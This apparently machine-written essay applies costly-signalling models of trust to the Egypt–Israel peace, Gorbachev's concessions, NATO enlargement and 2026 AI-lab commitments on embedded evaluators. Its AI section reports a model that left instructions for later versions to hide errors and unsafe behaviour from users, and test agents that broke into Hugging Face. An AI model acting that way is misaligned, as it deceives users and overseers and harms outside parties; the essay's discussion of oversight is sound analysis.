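Sadat had asked the Knesset for withdrawal to the 1967 borders and a Palestinian state. Begin replied by defending Israel's claim to the land and offering to admit Egyptian tourists, but he made no territorial concession. Avigdor Ben-Gal, who led Israel's northern command, told the other generals that Begin's speech was a serious mistake because it did not even try to offer something that could move the process forward.

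Osgood had warned that a rival may read a large, sudden concession as weakness, and some of Begin's supporters read Sadat's visit that way. Geula Cohen, a member of the Knesset from Begin's party, said that it "proves it doesn't pay to be moderate". Begin then offered to return almost all of Sinai but proposed only limited autonomy for the Arabs of the West Bank. Sadat broke off the political talks in January 1978.

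Public trust still made concessions easier. Just before the Camp David summit, a poll reported in the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily Cable* (1978) found that more than 60% of Israelis would return some of the West Bank for an agreement with Egypt. Begin never had to return any of it. After 12 days of talks led by President Jimmy Carter, he and Sadat signed the Camp David accords on 17 September 1978. Begin gave up the Israeli settlements in Sinai, which he had wanted to keep, and 70% of Israelis in Peled's surveys approved. The accords promised the Palestinians negotiations on autonomy, far less than the state Sadat had demanded.

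### Sinai in stages

Egypt and Israel signed their peace treaty in March 1979. Israel was to leave about two-thirds of Sinai within nine months of ratification and the rest within three years. Egypt would exchange ambassadors with Israel after the first withdrawal, while Israel still held its main airbases in Sinai, most of its settlements there and the port that controlled access to Israel's southern harbour.

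Withdrawing in stages made up for the unequal risks the two sides took. Egypt could recall an ambassador in a day, but Israel could recover Sinai only by war. If betrayal after a complete withdrawal would have meant a loss of 4 for Israel, in the terms used earlier, Israel would have needed trust of 80% to withdraw all at once. If keeping the last third reduced that loss to 1 while Israel already had recognition, trust of 50% would have been enough for the first stage. Limits on Egyptian forces in Sinai lowered the risk further, because an army preparing to attack would first have had to cross a largely empty desert in plain breach of the treaty.

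The United States reduced the remaining danger. It agreed to help build replacement airbases inside Israel, help secure its oil supply, and arrange an observer force if the United Nations did not provide one. Gur, by then retired, had said in February 1979 that American troops in Sinai could guarantee a peace, according to JTA's *Gur* (1979). American soldiers were stationed there in 1982 as part of a multinational force.

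Sadat was assassinated between the two stages of the withdrawal, which tested whether his promise would bind a successor. Hosni Mubarak kept the treaty, and Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982, removing the last settlers. Rosato's warning that a new leader may have new intentions fully applied here, but if Mubarak had broken the treaty before the withdrawal was complete, Egypt would have lost the rest of Sinai and probably American aid.

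### The war and American pressure

Sceptics can argue that the visit mattered little compared with the war of 1973 and American pressure. Aharon Yariv, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, traced the visit's "first seed" to the war, in which Arab armies attacked in ideal conditions and still failed to win. Weizman thought that Egypt's military weakness helped bring Sadat to Jerusalem. In Stein's *Interview with General Mohamed Abdel Ghani el-Gamasy*, the Egyptian general recalled Sadat telling him in January 1974 that Egypt was making peace with the United States, not with Israel.

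The 1973 war explains a good deal. It ended the confidence that had made Israelis see no need to change their position in 1972, and it left Sadat with few ways to recover the Sinai except by negotiating. But it cannot explain why Israelis came to trust him, since most still expected an Egyptian attack two years later.

American pressure explains the timing of the visit poorly, because Carter was trying to convene a conference in Geneva and Sadat's offer surprised him. It explains the treaty much better, because trust had fallen by the winter of 1978–79 and the two governments needed six months of American mediation to settle the details. Carter might have brought them to terms over Sinai without the visit, since Israeli leaders had long been willing to return much of it for a real peace. But those leaders would then have had to persuade a public that, when last polled on the question in 1975,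 did not expect Egypt to keep an agreement.

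## Gorbachev's concessions and the end of the Cold War, 1985-1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He needed several years and a series of increasingly large concessions to win the trust of most Western leaders, whereas Sadat had won the trust of most Israelis with one visit. Kydd uses those years to test his model of how costly signals build trust. He argues that Western opinion changed when Gorbachev began to do things that a hostile Soviet Union would have refused to do.

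The two sides deeply distrusted each other at the start. At his first press conference as president, in 1981, Ronald Reagan accused Soviet leaders of reserving the right to lie and cheat. Officials in his administration believed that Moscow had violated every arms agreement it had signed. Gorbachev complained in 1985 that the Americans promised stability while trying to wreck the military balance. Yet in Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era.

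### Five steps, from cheap to costly

| Soviet step | Dates | What Moscow gave up | Western response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests | August 1985 to February 1987 | Testing, for about eighteen months | The United States refused to join and went on testing |
| INF treaty | Signed December 1987 | 1,846 missiles, against 846 American ones | The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 |
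| Withdrawal from Afghanistan | May 1988 to February 1989 | A war it had fought since 1979 | The United States welcomed the withdrawal but kept arming the rebels |
| Cut in conventional forces | Announced December 1988 | 500,000 soldiers and 10,000 tanks | The new Bush administration spent months reviewing its policy, then proposed cuts on both sides |
| Non-intervention in Eastern Europe | 1989 | Its hold on its allies | Bush met Gorbachev at Malta and offered to ease trade restrictions |

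The test halt followed Osgood's rules closely. Gorbachev announced it in advance, began it on the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended it several times even though the United States did not join, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. American officials answered that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests and could easily pause. They also wanted to keep testing new American weapons, and would have wanted to even if they had trusted Moscow more.

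Gorbachev also made an early offer to stop deploying intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviet Union already had far more of them than NATO, so a freeze would have preserved its lead. Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, reports Kydd's finding that neither of these 1985 offers had much effect on what Americans believed about Soviet motives.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had first proposed a "zero option" for the longer-range missiles in this group in 1981. The Soviet Union then had hundreds of them and the United States had none in Europe, so many people assumed he expected a refusal. To get the treaty, Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to American missile defence. He also gave up the SS-23, which Soviet negotiators had claimed was too short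 in range to count.

In his book, Kydd calls the INF Treaty the first important costly signal. The Soviet missiles could reach West Germany but not the United States, so a government that wanted to divide NATO would have valued them highly. Giving them up was a weaker signal than their number suggests, though, because Moscow kept thousands of long-range warheads that could hit the same cities. The treaty also removed American missiles that could strike Soviet territory within minutes, which any Soviet government would have wanted. It is harder to see why a hostile government would have let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories for up to thirteen years. Inspectors can learn more than they came to check, so Gorbachev had to trust Reagan somewhat before he could accept them.

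The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan addressed a Western fear, since the 1979 invasion had ended what was left of détente. But Soviet forces were not winning, so a hostile government might also have withdrawn. The most informative sign of Soviet intentions may be that the troops left on schedule while the United States was still supplying the Afghan resistance.

Gorbachev announced a cut in conventional forces at the United Nations on 7 December 1988 and asked for nothing in return. Khrushchev had cut about four times as many men in the 1950s and changed few minds. Eisenhower had complained then that the Russians were sending home men they did not need and keeping their submarines. Gorbachev's cut would have answered that complaint because it included six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with the units that would have carried a Soviet army across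 West German rivers. A government with no plan to cross those rivers lost little by withdrawing these forces.

In 1989 Poland elected a parliament that chose a non-communist prime minister, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and on 9 November crowds crossed the Berlin Wall. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms in 1968, so observers knew that a Soviet government determined to keep its empire would use force. A Soviet Union that hoped to attack or intimidate Western Europe needed control of Eastern Europe more than any missile, and after 1989 it could regain that control only by invading several countries at once.

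### What changed Western minds

Kydd sampled a wide range of American opinion, including political leaders, commentators and newspaper editorials, rather than following one president's beliefs. According to Walsh, he found that trust grew after the INF treaty, the Afghan withdrawal, the troop cuts and the acceptance of revolution in Eastern Europe. The change extended from the liberal left to conservatives such as Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz.

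The arithmetic from earlier sections shows how a series of concessions could build trust. Suppose a Western official in early 1985 thought there was a 10% chance that the Soviet government was benign. Suppose also that a benign government was only 1.125 times as likely as a hostile one to halt its tests, but twice as likely to accept the INF terms, 1.5 times as likely to leave Afghanistan, twice as likely to make the cuts of 1988, and nine times as likely to let Eastern Europe go. After each concession in turn, the official's trust should have risen to 11%, 20%, 27%, 43% and finally 87%.

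Those ratios are invented, and the calculation is right only if each step is independent evidence. If one cause, such as a shortage of money, would have led a hostile government to take several of the steps, the later ones add less evidence.

The test halt is a problem for Osgood's view that persistence would wear down a rival's suspicion, because the United States did not pause its own testing in the eighteen months the halt lasted. The cuts announced at the United Nations also followed his method, since Gorbachev declared them unilaterally and set a deadline. They differed from the test halt mainly in that a hostile government would have given up more by making them, which supports Kydd. But the cuts came after the INF treaty and three years of summits, so the case cannot show how the United States would have responded to them as an opening move.

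Scholars still disagree about whether the two governments came to trust each other at all. *The End of the Cold War*, a book chapter covering 1985 to 1990, uses the same Soviet steps that Kydd studied to examine whether leaders grew confident of each other's benign intentions or stayed uncertain. Rosato thinks they stayed uncertain. The conduct of the Bush administration gives his view some support, because Reagan's trust in Gorbachev did not automatically carry over to it. Reagan had made his peace with Gorbachev by the time he left office, but in January 1989 Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that the Cold War was not over and suspected Gorbachev of trying to split the Western alliance.

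Walsh points to a different gap, between what Americans believed and what they did. By 1990 the United States was willing to restructure NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow, but it offered little economic help, which arguably mattered more to the Soviet Union and the new governments of Eastern Europe. Walsh explains this by dropping the assumption that a state has a single set of beliefs and preferences. A steady series of costly signals should bring hawks and doves to similar beliefs about a rival, but it does not settle who pays for the response. Bush and the Democrats who controlled Congress agreed on political cooperation, but Bush wanted to offer much less aid than the Democrats did and was able to block them. A state that sends such signals can therefore reassure its rival and still receive less than it hoped for.

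### Conversations and missile counts

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo has compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary's intentions, using British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She finds that intelligence agencies rely mainly on the adversary's weapons and forces, which they have the staff and methods to count, while leaders rely on their own theories about the adversary and on vivid personal impressions, above all from private meetings.

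Reagan and Shultz revised their opinion of Soviet intentions after long talks with Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, started with a more pessimistic view and hardly changed his mind. The intelligence agencies meanwhile watched the Soviet arsenal, which was shrinking slowly and still being modernised.

Yarhi-Milo's finding complicates Kydd's account. In his model a friendly conversation is cheap talk, because a hostile leader can be charming too, so Reagan should have waited for deeds. Reagan did not wait for all of them. When he spoke in Red Square in May 1988, the INF treaty had been signed and the first Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, but Gorbachev had not yet announced the troop cuts, and Eastern Europe was still under communist rule. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was right when she declared in December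 1984, before Gorbachev led the country, that she could do business with him. But Neville Chamberlain, whose government is one of Yarhi-Milo's cases, also trusted his impressions from meeting Hitler, and he was badly wrong.

### Reform at home as a signal

Soviet reforms offer another reason Reagan and Thatcher changed their minds so early. In December 1986 Gorbachev let the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, return from internal exile. Shultz wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's most severe sceptics. The number of Jews allowed to emigrate rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to many times that in 1988. New laws permitted some private enterprise, and censors released films and books that attacked Stalin.

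Gorbachev's domestic reforms could signal his foreign aims even though they did not reduce the number of missiles pointed at the West, because a government that tolerates criticism and private business at home probably has different aims abroad from one that jails its critics. A government that expects to be cheated will not cut its arms, because the benefit depends heavily on whether its rival cuts too. It could still free a dissident or legalise a café, since the benefit of doing so depends mostly on what it wants for its own country.

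The payoffs used throughout can show how much this matters. Suppose a share *w* of a government's payoff depends only on its own choice, with a benign government valuing reform at 2 and refusal at 1, and the rest depends on the rival as before. If the benign government is certain that its rival will exploit it, reform yields 2*w* − (1 − *w*), or 3*w* − 1, while refusal yields *w*. Reform is better once *w* is above one half. The same expressions gave the required level of trust earlier, with *t* in place of *w*, so a benign government can gain from reform without trusting its rival if enough of its payoff depends only on its own choice.

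In Kydd's game, with trust at 10%, the size of a foreign concession had to be between 0.20 and 0.25. When *w* is above one half, a domestic reform also has no upper limit, because a benign government gains from the reform itself and can make it as large as it likes. The lower limit stays the same because a hostile government still dislikes the reform. Gorbachev's largest early steps were at home, where by this reasoning he had the least to fear from Washington.

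The timing of Soviet domestic reform fits the change in American views. In 1987 Shultz and Gorbachev talked at length in Moscow about economic reform, and Shultz told Reagan that the Soviet Union was changing. Days before Reagan's speech in Red Square, the Communist Party published proposals for contested elections and more independent courts. The American ambassador, Jack Matlock, told Reagan that the Soviet Union would "never be the same". The party conference that followed barely discussed foreign policy. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst later said that by the end of 1988 nobody could still argue that it was just talk.

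Domestic reform is always less closely linked to foreign policy than tanks are to invasion, which makes it a weaker signal of a state's intentions abroad. Gorbachev's first aim was to make the Soviet economy work, and a hostile leader might have wanted that too, as a breathing space before renewed competition. Some Americans suspected that this was Gorbachev's plan.

The content of a reform also matters less than whether it fits the receiving state's aims. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a communist agent, because he had once had communist ties. The United States at first withheld support. Park's government then suppressed communists and pushed through economic changes without democratic consent, and by October the American ambassador reported that it offered "much hope". Repression reassured the United States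 in South Korea, as liberalisation did in the Soviet Union, because each suggested which side the government would take.

### Whether a concession forced by weakness can reassure

The simplest explanation of Gorbachev's concessions is that the Soviet Union's serious economic trouble by the mid-1980s left him no alternative. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) develop this explanation most fully in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. The Soviet Union was falling behind the West and was cut off from the research and production that companies were spreading across many countries. They argue that these pressures were much stronger than earlier scholars had assumed, and that the new ideas credited to Gorbachev's circle were largely a product of them.

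Their test looks at hard-liners, officials who felt the same economic pressure but had little exposure to the new ideas or resisted them. If these officials also came to favour retreat, belief in the new ideas cannot be the main cause. In *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, Suri gives more weight to individuals. He argues that a persuasive explanation must include both the leaders, particularly Gorbachev and Reagan, and the economic and social forces around them.

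In Kydd's argument, the cause of a concession matters because it changes how likely a hostile government was to make it. In the earlier example, trust rose from 20% to 43% after an act that 90% of benign governments and 30% of hostile ones would perform. If poverty would have driven 70% of hostile governments to do the same, trust should rise only to 24%. Dulles explained away Soviet concessions in the same way in the 1950s.

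Economic decline explains the military cuts and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, which saved money, better than it explains the decision not to use force in Eastern Europe. Soviet troops were already there, and poor governments have often fought to keep what they held. Brooks and Wohlforth could reply that a crackdown would have ended any hope of Western credit and technology. That is plausible, but it assumes that Gorbachev's government wanted trade with the West more than it wanted an empire, which is what Western leaders were trying to find out.

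A concession can also make the other side safer without proving anything about motives. When Soviet tank and bridging units left Central Europe, NATO could expect more warning of an attack and smaller losses if it had misjudged Moscow. A smaller possible loss lowers the trust needed for restraint, as with Israel's staged withdrawal from Sinai. A Western government could therefore have become more willing to show restraint even if its opinion of Gorbachev had not changed.

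This second route works only while the weakness lasts. A state that disarms because it is poor may rearm once it recovers, so the receiver must judge how long each concession would take to reverse. Rebuilding 1,846 destroyed missiles would have taken years, and reoccupying Eastern Europe would have meant war, but demobilised soldiers could have returned within months. Gorbachev's record on the use of force was also mixed. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, which had declared independence the year before. Western governments protested but went on dealing with him.

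### The initiatives of September and October 1991

In August 1991 hard-liners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break up. It had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea, spread across several republics. Bush feared that the Soviets would lose control of them. On 27 September he announced on television that the United States would cut its own tactical weapons, and he asked Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev replied eight days later.

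| Weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy them all | Destroy them all, and nuclear mines too |
| Tactical weapons on surface ships and attack submarines | Remove them all, destroy many and store the rest | Remove them all, destroy some and store the rest |
| Bombs for tactical aircraft | Keep them in Europe | Offer to store them if the United States does the same |
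| Long-range bombers and some long-range missiles | Take them off alert | Take them off alert |
| Nuclear tests | No change | Stop for a year |

Bidgood counts Bush, with Kennedy, as a president who used Osgood's approach. Bush's conduct closely resembled it, since he acted first, announced each measure, asked for a reply and let Moscow choose its form. Gorbachev went further than Bush in several areas and repeated his offer of a nuclear test halt. The United States again declined to join immediately, but Congress imposed a halt in 1992.

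This approach was much faster than negotiating a treaty. Work on START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, began in 1982, but Bush and Gorbachev did not sign it until July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994. By contrast, Russia had brought home the tactical warheads from the other former Soviet republics by May 1992, and the United States had removed its tactical nuclear weapons from its ships by the middle of that year. A treaty of the usual kind would still have been under negotiation when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

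Parallel announcements saved time by leaving out what negotiators argue over. The two sides did not declare how many tactical weapons they had, agree on definitions, admit inspectors or accept a legal obligation. An artillery shell in a bunker is far easier to hide than a missile on a launcher, and the two governments had no experience of counting each other's warheads. Russian officials later said that they had cut their tactical arsenal by about three quarters. Since 2004, American officials have complained that Russia did not keep all its promises, and they estimate that it has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads left. Neither claim can be verified, because nobody recorded the number at the start.

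Inspections under the 1987 INF treaty assured each government that the other had destroyed its banned missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction and stayed at the missile factories until 2001. Neither government has the same assurance about the nuclear artillery shells that both pledged to eliminate in 1991, because those pledges included no inspections. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a new missile of the type banned by the INF treaty, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

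The initiatives were weak evidence of benign intent, like Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. American generals no longer wanted nuclear shells that would have exploded on German soil, and the navy was glad to free the space on its ships. Both presidents also wanted the Soviet weapons secured, whatever they thought of each other. These motives made the exchange easy, which suggests that parallel action without verification suits cases in which each side would want to take its own step even if the other cheated.

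### NATO enlargement

The trust that had grown by 1991 came under strain when Poland, Hungary and other former Soviet allies asked to join NATO. Kydd's 2001 article *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* analysed enlargement as a policy that gains the trust of some states and loses that of others.

NATO required new members to have democratic institutions and civilian control of the army, and expected them to settle disputes over borders and minorities with their neighbours. Hungary, which had lost much of its territory after the First World War, signed treaties with Slovakia in 1995 and Romania in 1996 that accepted the existing borders. In Kydd's terms, meeting the conditions was a costly signal. A government that hoped to recover lost land would have given up much more by meeting them than one that did not, so meeting them gave existing members and the applicants' own neighbours a reason to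 trust the newcomers.

Russia saw the same policy from outside, as an alliance formed against Moscow moving towards its border. A hostile NATO would have been at least as keen to enlarge as a benign one. Suppose a Russian official thought there was a 60% chance that NATO was benign, and that nine in ten hostile alliances would enlarge in these circumstances but only five in ten benign ones. Enlargement should then have lowered his trust to 45%, below the 50% needed for restraint. The numbers are invented, but they show how a benign Russia could come to treat NATO as a threat without any error of reasoning. The more closely the conditions made the new members cooperate, the stronger the alliance that Russia had to judge.

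Gorbachev had few guarantees against this. In February 1990, while discussing German unification, the American secretary of state, James Baker, told him that NATO's jurisdiction would not move eastward. The treaty signed that September restricted foreign troops and nuclear weapons only in the former East Germany. Gorbachev had given up a position in Europe that his successors could not recover, and part of what he received in return was a spoken assurance from a government that would soon be much stronger than his own.

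NATO tried to repair the damage in 1997 by signing the Founding Act with Russia. The allies declared that they had no intention of placing nuclear weapons on the territory of new members and would not permanently station substantial combat forces there. NATO could withdraw these promises without penalty. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined on 12 March 1999. Twelve days later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, without authorisation from the UN Security Council and against Russian objections. Russian officials who had told their colleagues that the alliance was purely defensive now had to explain why it was attacking a state that had not attacked any of its members.

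## Restraint between AI developers

On 12 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic made an opening move of the kind Osgood had recommended to governments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing access inside a company to check its safety practices, and he urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to match the offer. By the end of November both companies had signed agreements with assessors, on quite different terms, and Anthropic had put off training its next model.

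### Several rivals and a shared danger

AI developers face something like a security dilemma. A company that speeds up to avoid falling behind gives its rivals a reason to hurry, even if all of them would rather spend longer on safety. In the payoff tables, arming corresponds to rushing out more powerful models, and restraint to taking the time to make them safe. The counterpart of a hostile state is better described as a careless developer, which would use a rival's delay to pull ahead but need not wish anyone harm.

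Anthropic has to consider OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies. Suppose that each of four rivals has an 80% chance of being benign, independently of the others, and that one careless rival is enough to spoil the benefits of restraint. The chance that all four are benign is only 41%, which is too low to justify restraint under the payoffs used earlier, although 80% would be high enough if there were only one rival.

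A company that delays a product also loses sales, and its investors may object. But restraint can also benefit a company. In remarks quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Amodei says he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. If good practices attract staff and customers, more companies will adopt them, but the practices will also become weaker signals, because a careless company would adopt them for the same reason.

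American antitrust law forbids competitors to conspire to restrict trade, and a joint promise by AI developers to hold back new models could fall under that ban even if the motive was safety. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a coupon publisher, for using a call with investors to invite its rival to collude, though the rival had not accepted. Separate public pledges, like those Bush and Gorbachev made in 1991, are legally safer than a contract, but a pledge that asks rivals to follow still carries some legal risk.

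The largest difference is that the technology may endanger the company that builds it. During training, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A fault like that threatens the developer as well as its rivals.

Suppose that accidents caused by rushing lower a developer's expected payoff by *c*, whatever its rivals do. Restraint is still worth 3*t* − 1, but rushing is now worth *t* − *c*, so the trust required for restraint falls from one half to (1 − *c*)/2. If *c* is 0.5, trust of 25% is enough. If *c* is above 1, even a careless developer does better to hold back. Accidents at a rival are left out because they threaten a developer whether or not it holds back.

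Developers disagree about how large the danger is, so a careless developer may believe it is small rather than want to exploit others. Evidence about the technology could change that belief, but reassurance would not.

### The September exchange

Before 2026, outside evaluators usually tested AI models on terms that the companies set. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. An earlier project had gone further, and METR (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for giving it more non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had received before.

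In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, concluded that outsiders would need the same access as employees to catch such problems.

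In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* First, companies would host embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards, with limited exemptions from antitrust law if necessary. Third, governments would seek agreements that included China and guarded against secret cheating. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

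As Osgood advised, Anthropic announced its step as part of a wider change of policy, let others choose how to respond, and risked little by going first. Altman replied faster than the Soviets ever replied to Kennedy, but he only promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and he gave up nothing until they arrived.

Carrying out the pledges took longer. On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Four days later OpenAI set out its own wishes, which included time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

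Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after its pledge, that a METR team had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reasons and the requirements, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. By then it had signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

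### Who may see and publish what

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have; no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Code, data and training results that bear on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected safety tests and safety documents |
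| Conversations | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI provides for context |
| Publication | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, over which Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | One report, on released models only |
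| Redaction | Narrow categories, and METR may dispute a cut in public | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Anthropic's terms resulted from bargaining. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and how Anthropic had recently become more open. METR is the only evaluator with such wide access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with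 METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own inspectors.

METR also works at OpenAI, on narrower terms. It will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was more limited than METR had proposed. The two have yet to settle a second study, of the systems that monitor models. Goodfire, which examines the inner workings of models, will mainly inform OpenAI's own researchers. In an earlier issue of thezvi, Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

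Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and its unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader study in early 2027.

### Was it what Altman had promised?

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired thought the company was walking back its pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's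 internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Mowshowitz objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Transluce describes the same limits, so the criticism does not depend on the motives of the fired researchers, who were in a dispute with OpenAI, or of Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI reportedly fired the three researchers for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration on safety, which may give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

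OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment, that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. It has some reason to limit access, because an assessor who works at several companies could carry one company's secrets to another. But Anthropic accepted wider terms from METR, which works at both companies, although it faces the same danger. Mowshowitz later judged that full employee-like access had not lasted at either company, because both had intellectual property to hide.

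The limits matter because they give a careless developer less to fear. Evaluators with free range might publish failures it had neglected, while a careful developer would have less to lose. Suppose that eight in ten careful developers and two in ten careless ones would admit evaluators on those terms. An observer who thought a developer had a 50% chance of being careful should raise that to 80% on seeing it admit them. If the company can choose the subject, the staff and the models, perhaps nine in ten careful developers and seven in ten careless ones would agree, and the observer's estimate should rise only to 56%. These figures are invented, but they show why the two programmes can differ greatly as evidence despite sharing a name.

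Some of OpenAI's terms are better than the critics acknowledged. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so refusing has a downside for OpenAI because readers will learn of it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluator's right to explain its own limits in public as essential. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. The Hugging Face attack came out of internal testing, so the ban limits what Transluce can publish about the stage of development that outsiders had most reason to fear.

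Reviewers may not learn much even with generous access. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially got two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident. Six people at Anthropic have more time but have to monitor a whole company.

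### Promises that depend on rivals

Promises of restraint can weaken. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

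In April 2025, OpenAI had already added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards. Under the clause, OpenAI might lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

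There is a reasonable case for conditional promises. A company that pauses while careless rivals press on may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer, and no one is reassured by a promise they don't expect it to keep. Osgood also made the size of each step depend on the rival's conduct, but he wanted the initiator to persist for a time without a reply, which neither clause requires. Two companies that each wait for the other to slow down are stuck, like two tit-for-tat players who have both stopped cooperating.

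OpenAI's clause has the clearer trigger because everyone can see a release, although judging the released system's safeguards is harder. Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself decides how far ahead it is. Both clauses let the least careful developer affect the standards of the rest. If one company releases a dangerous system, it makes the market more dangerous and allows OpenAI to relax its standards.

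The revisions also show why these promises were weak tied-hands signals. A government that breaks a treaty risks retaliation from its partner, whereas Anthropic broke no contract when it changed its policy, and the penalty was unfavourable reporting. A developer gives up little by making such a promise years before it has to act on it, and the sacrifice falls due when a powerful new model makes breaking the promise most tempting.

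### Delays, pauses and signatures

The four questions drawn from Kydd's model get widely varying answers for six acts by AI companies.

| Act | Dearer to a careless developer? | Visible to rivals? | Stakes | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Yes | Only after Anthropic disclosed it | Potentially very large | At any time, but not the lost lead |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Slightly, after an accident | Mostly through OpenAI's own statements | Weeks of work | Yes |
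| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Somewhat | Yes, since no release follows | One product | Yes |
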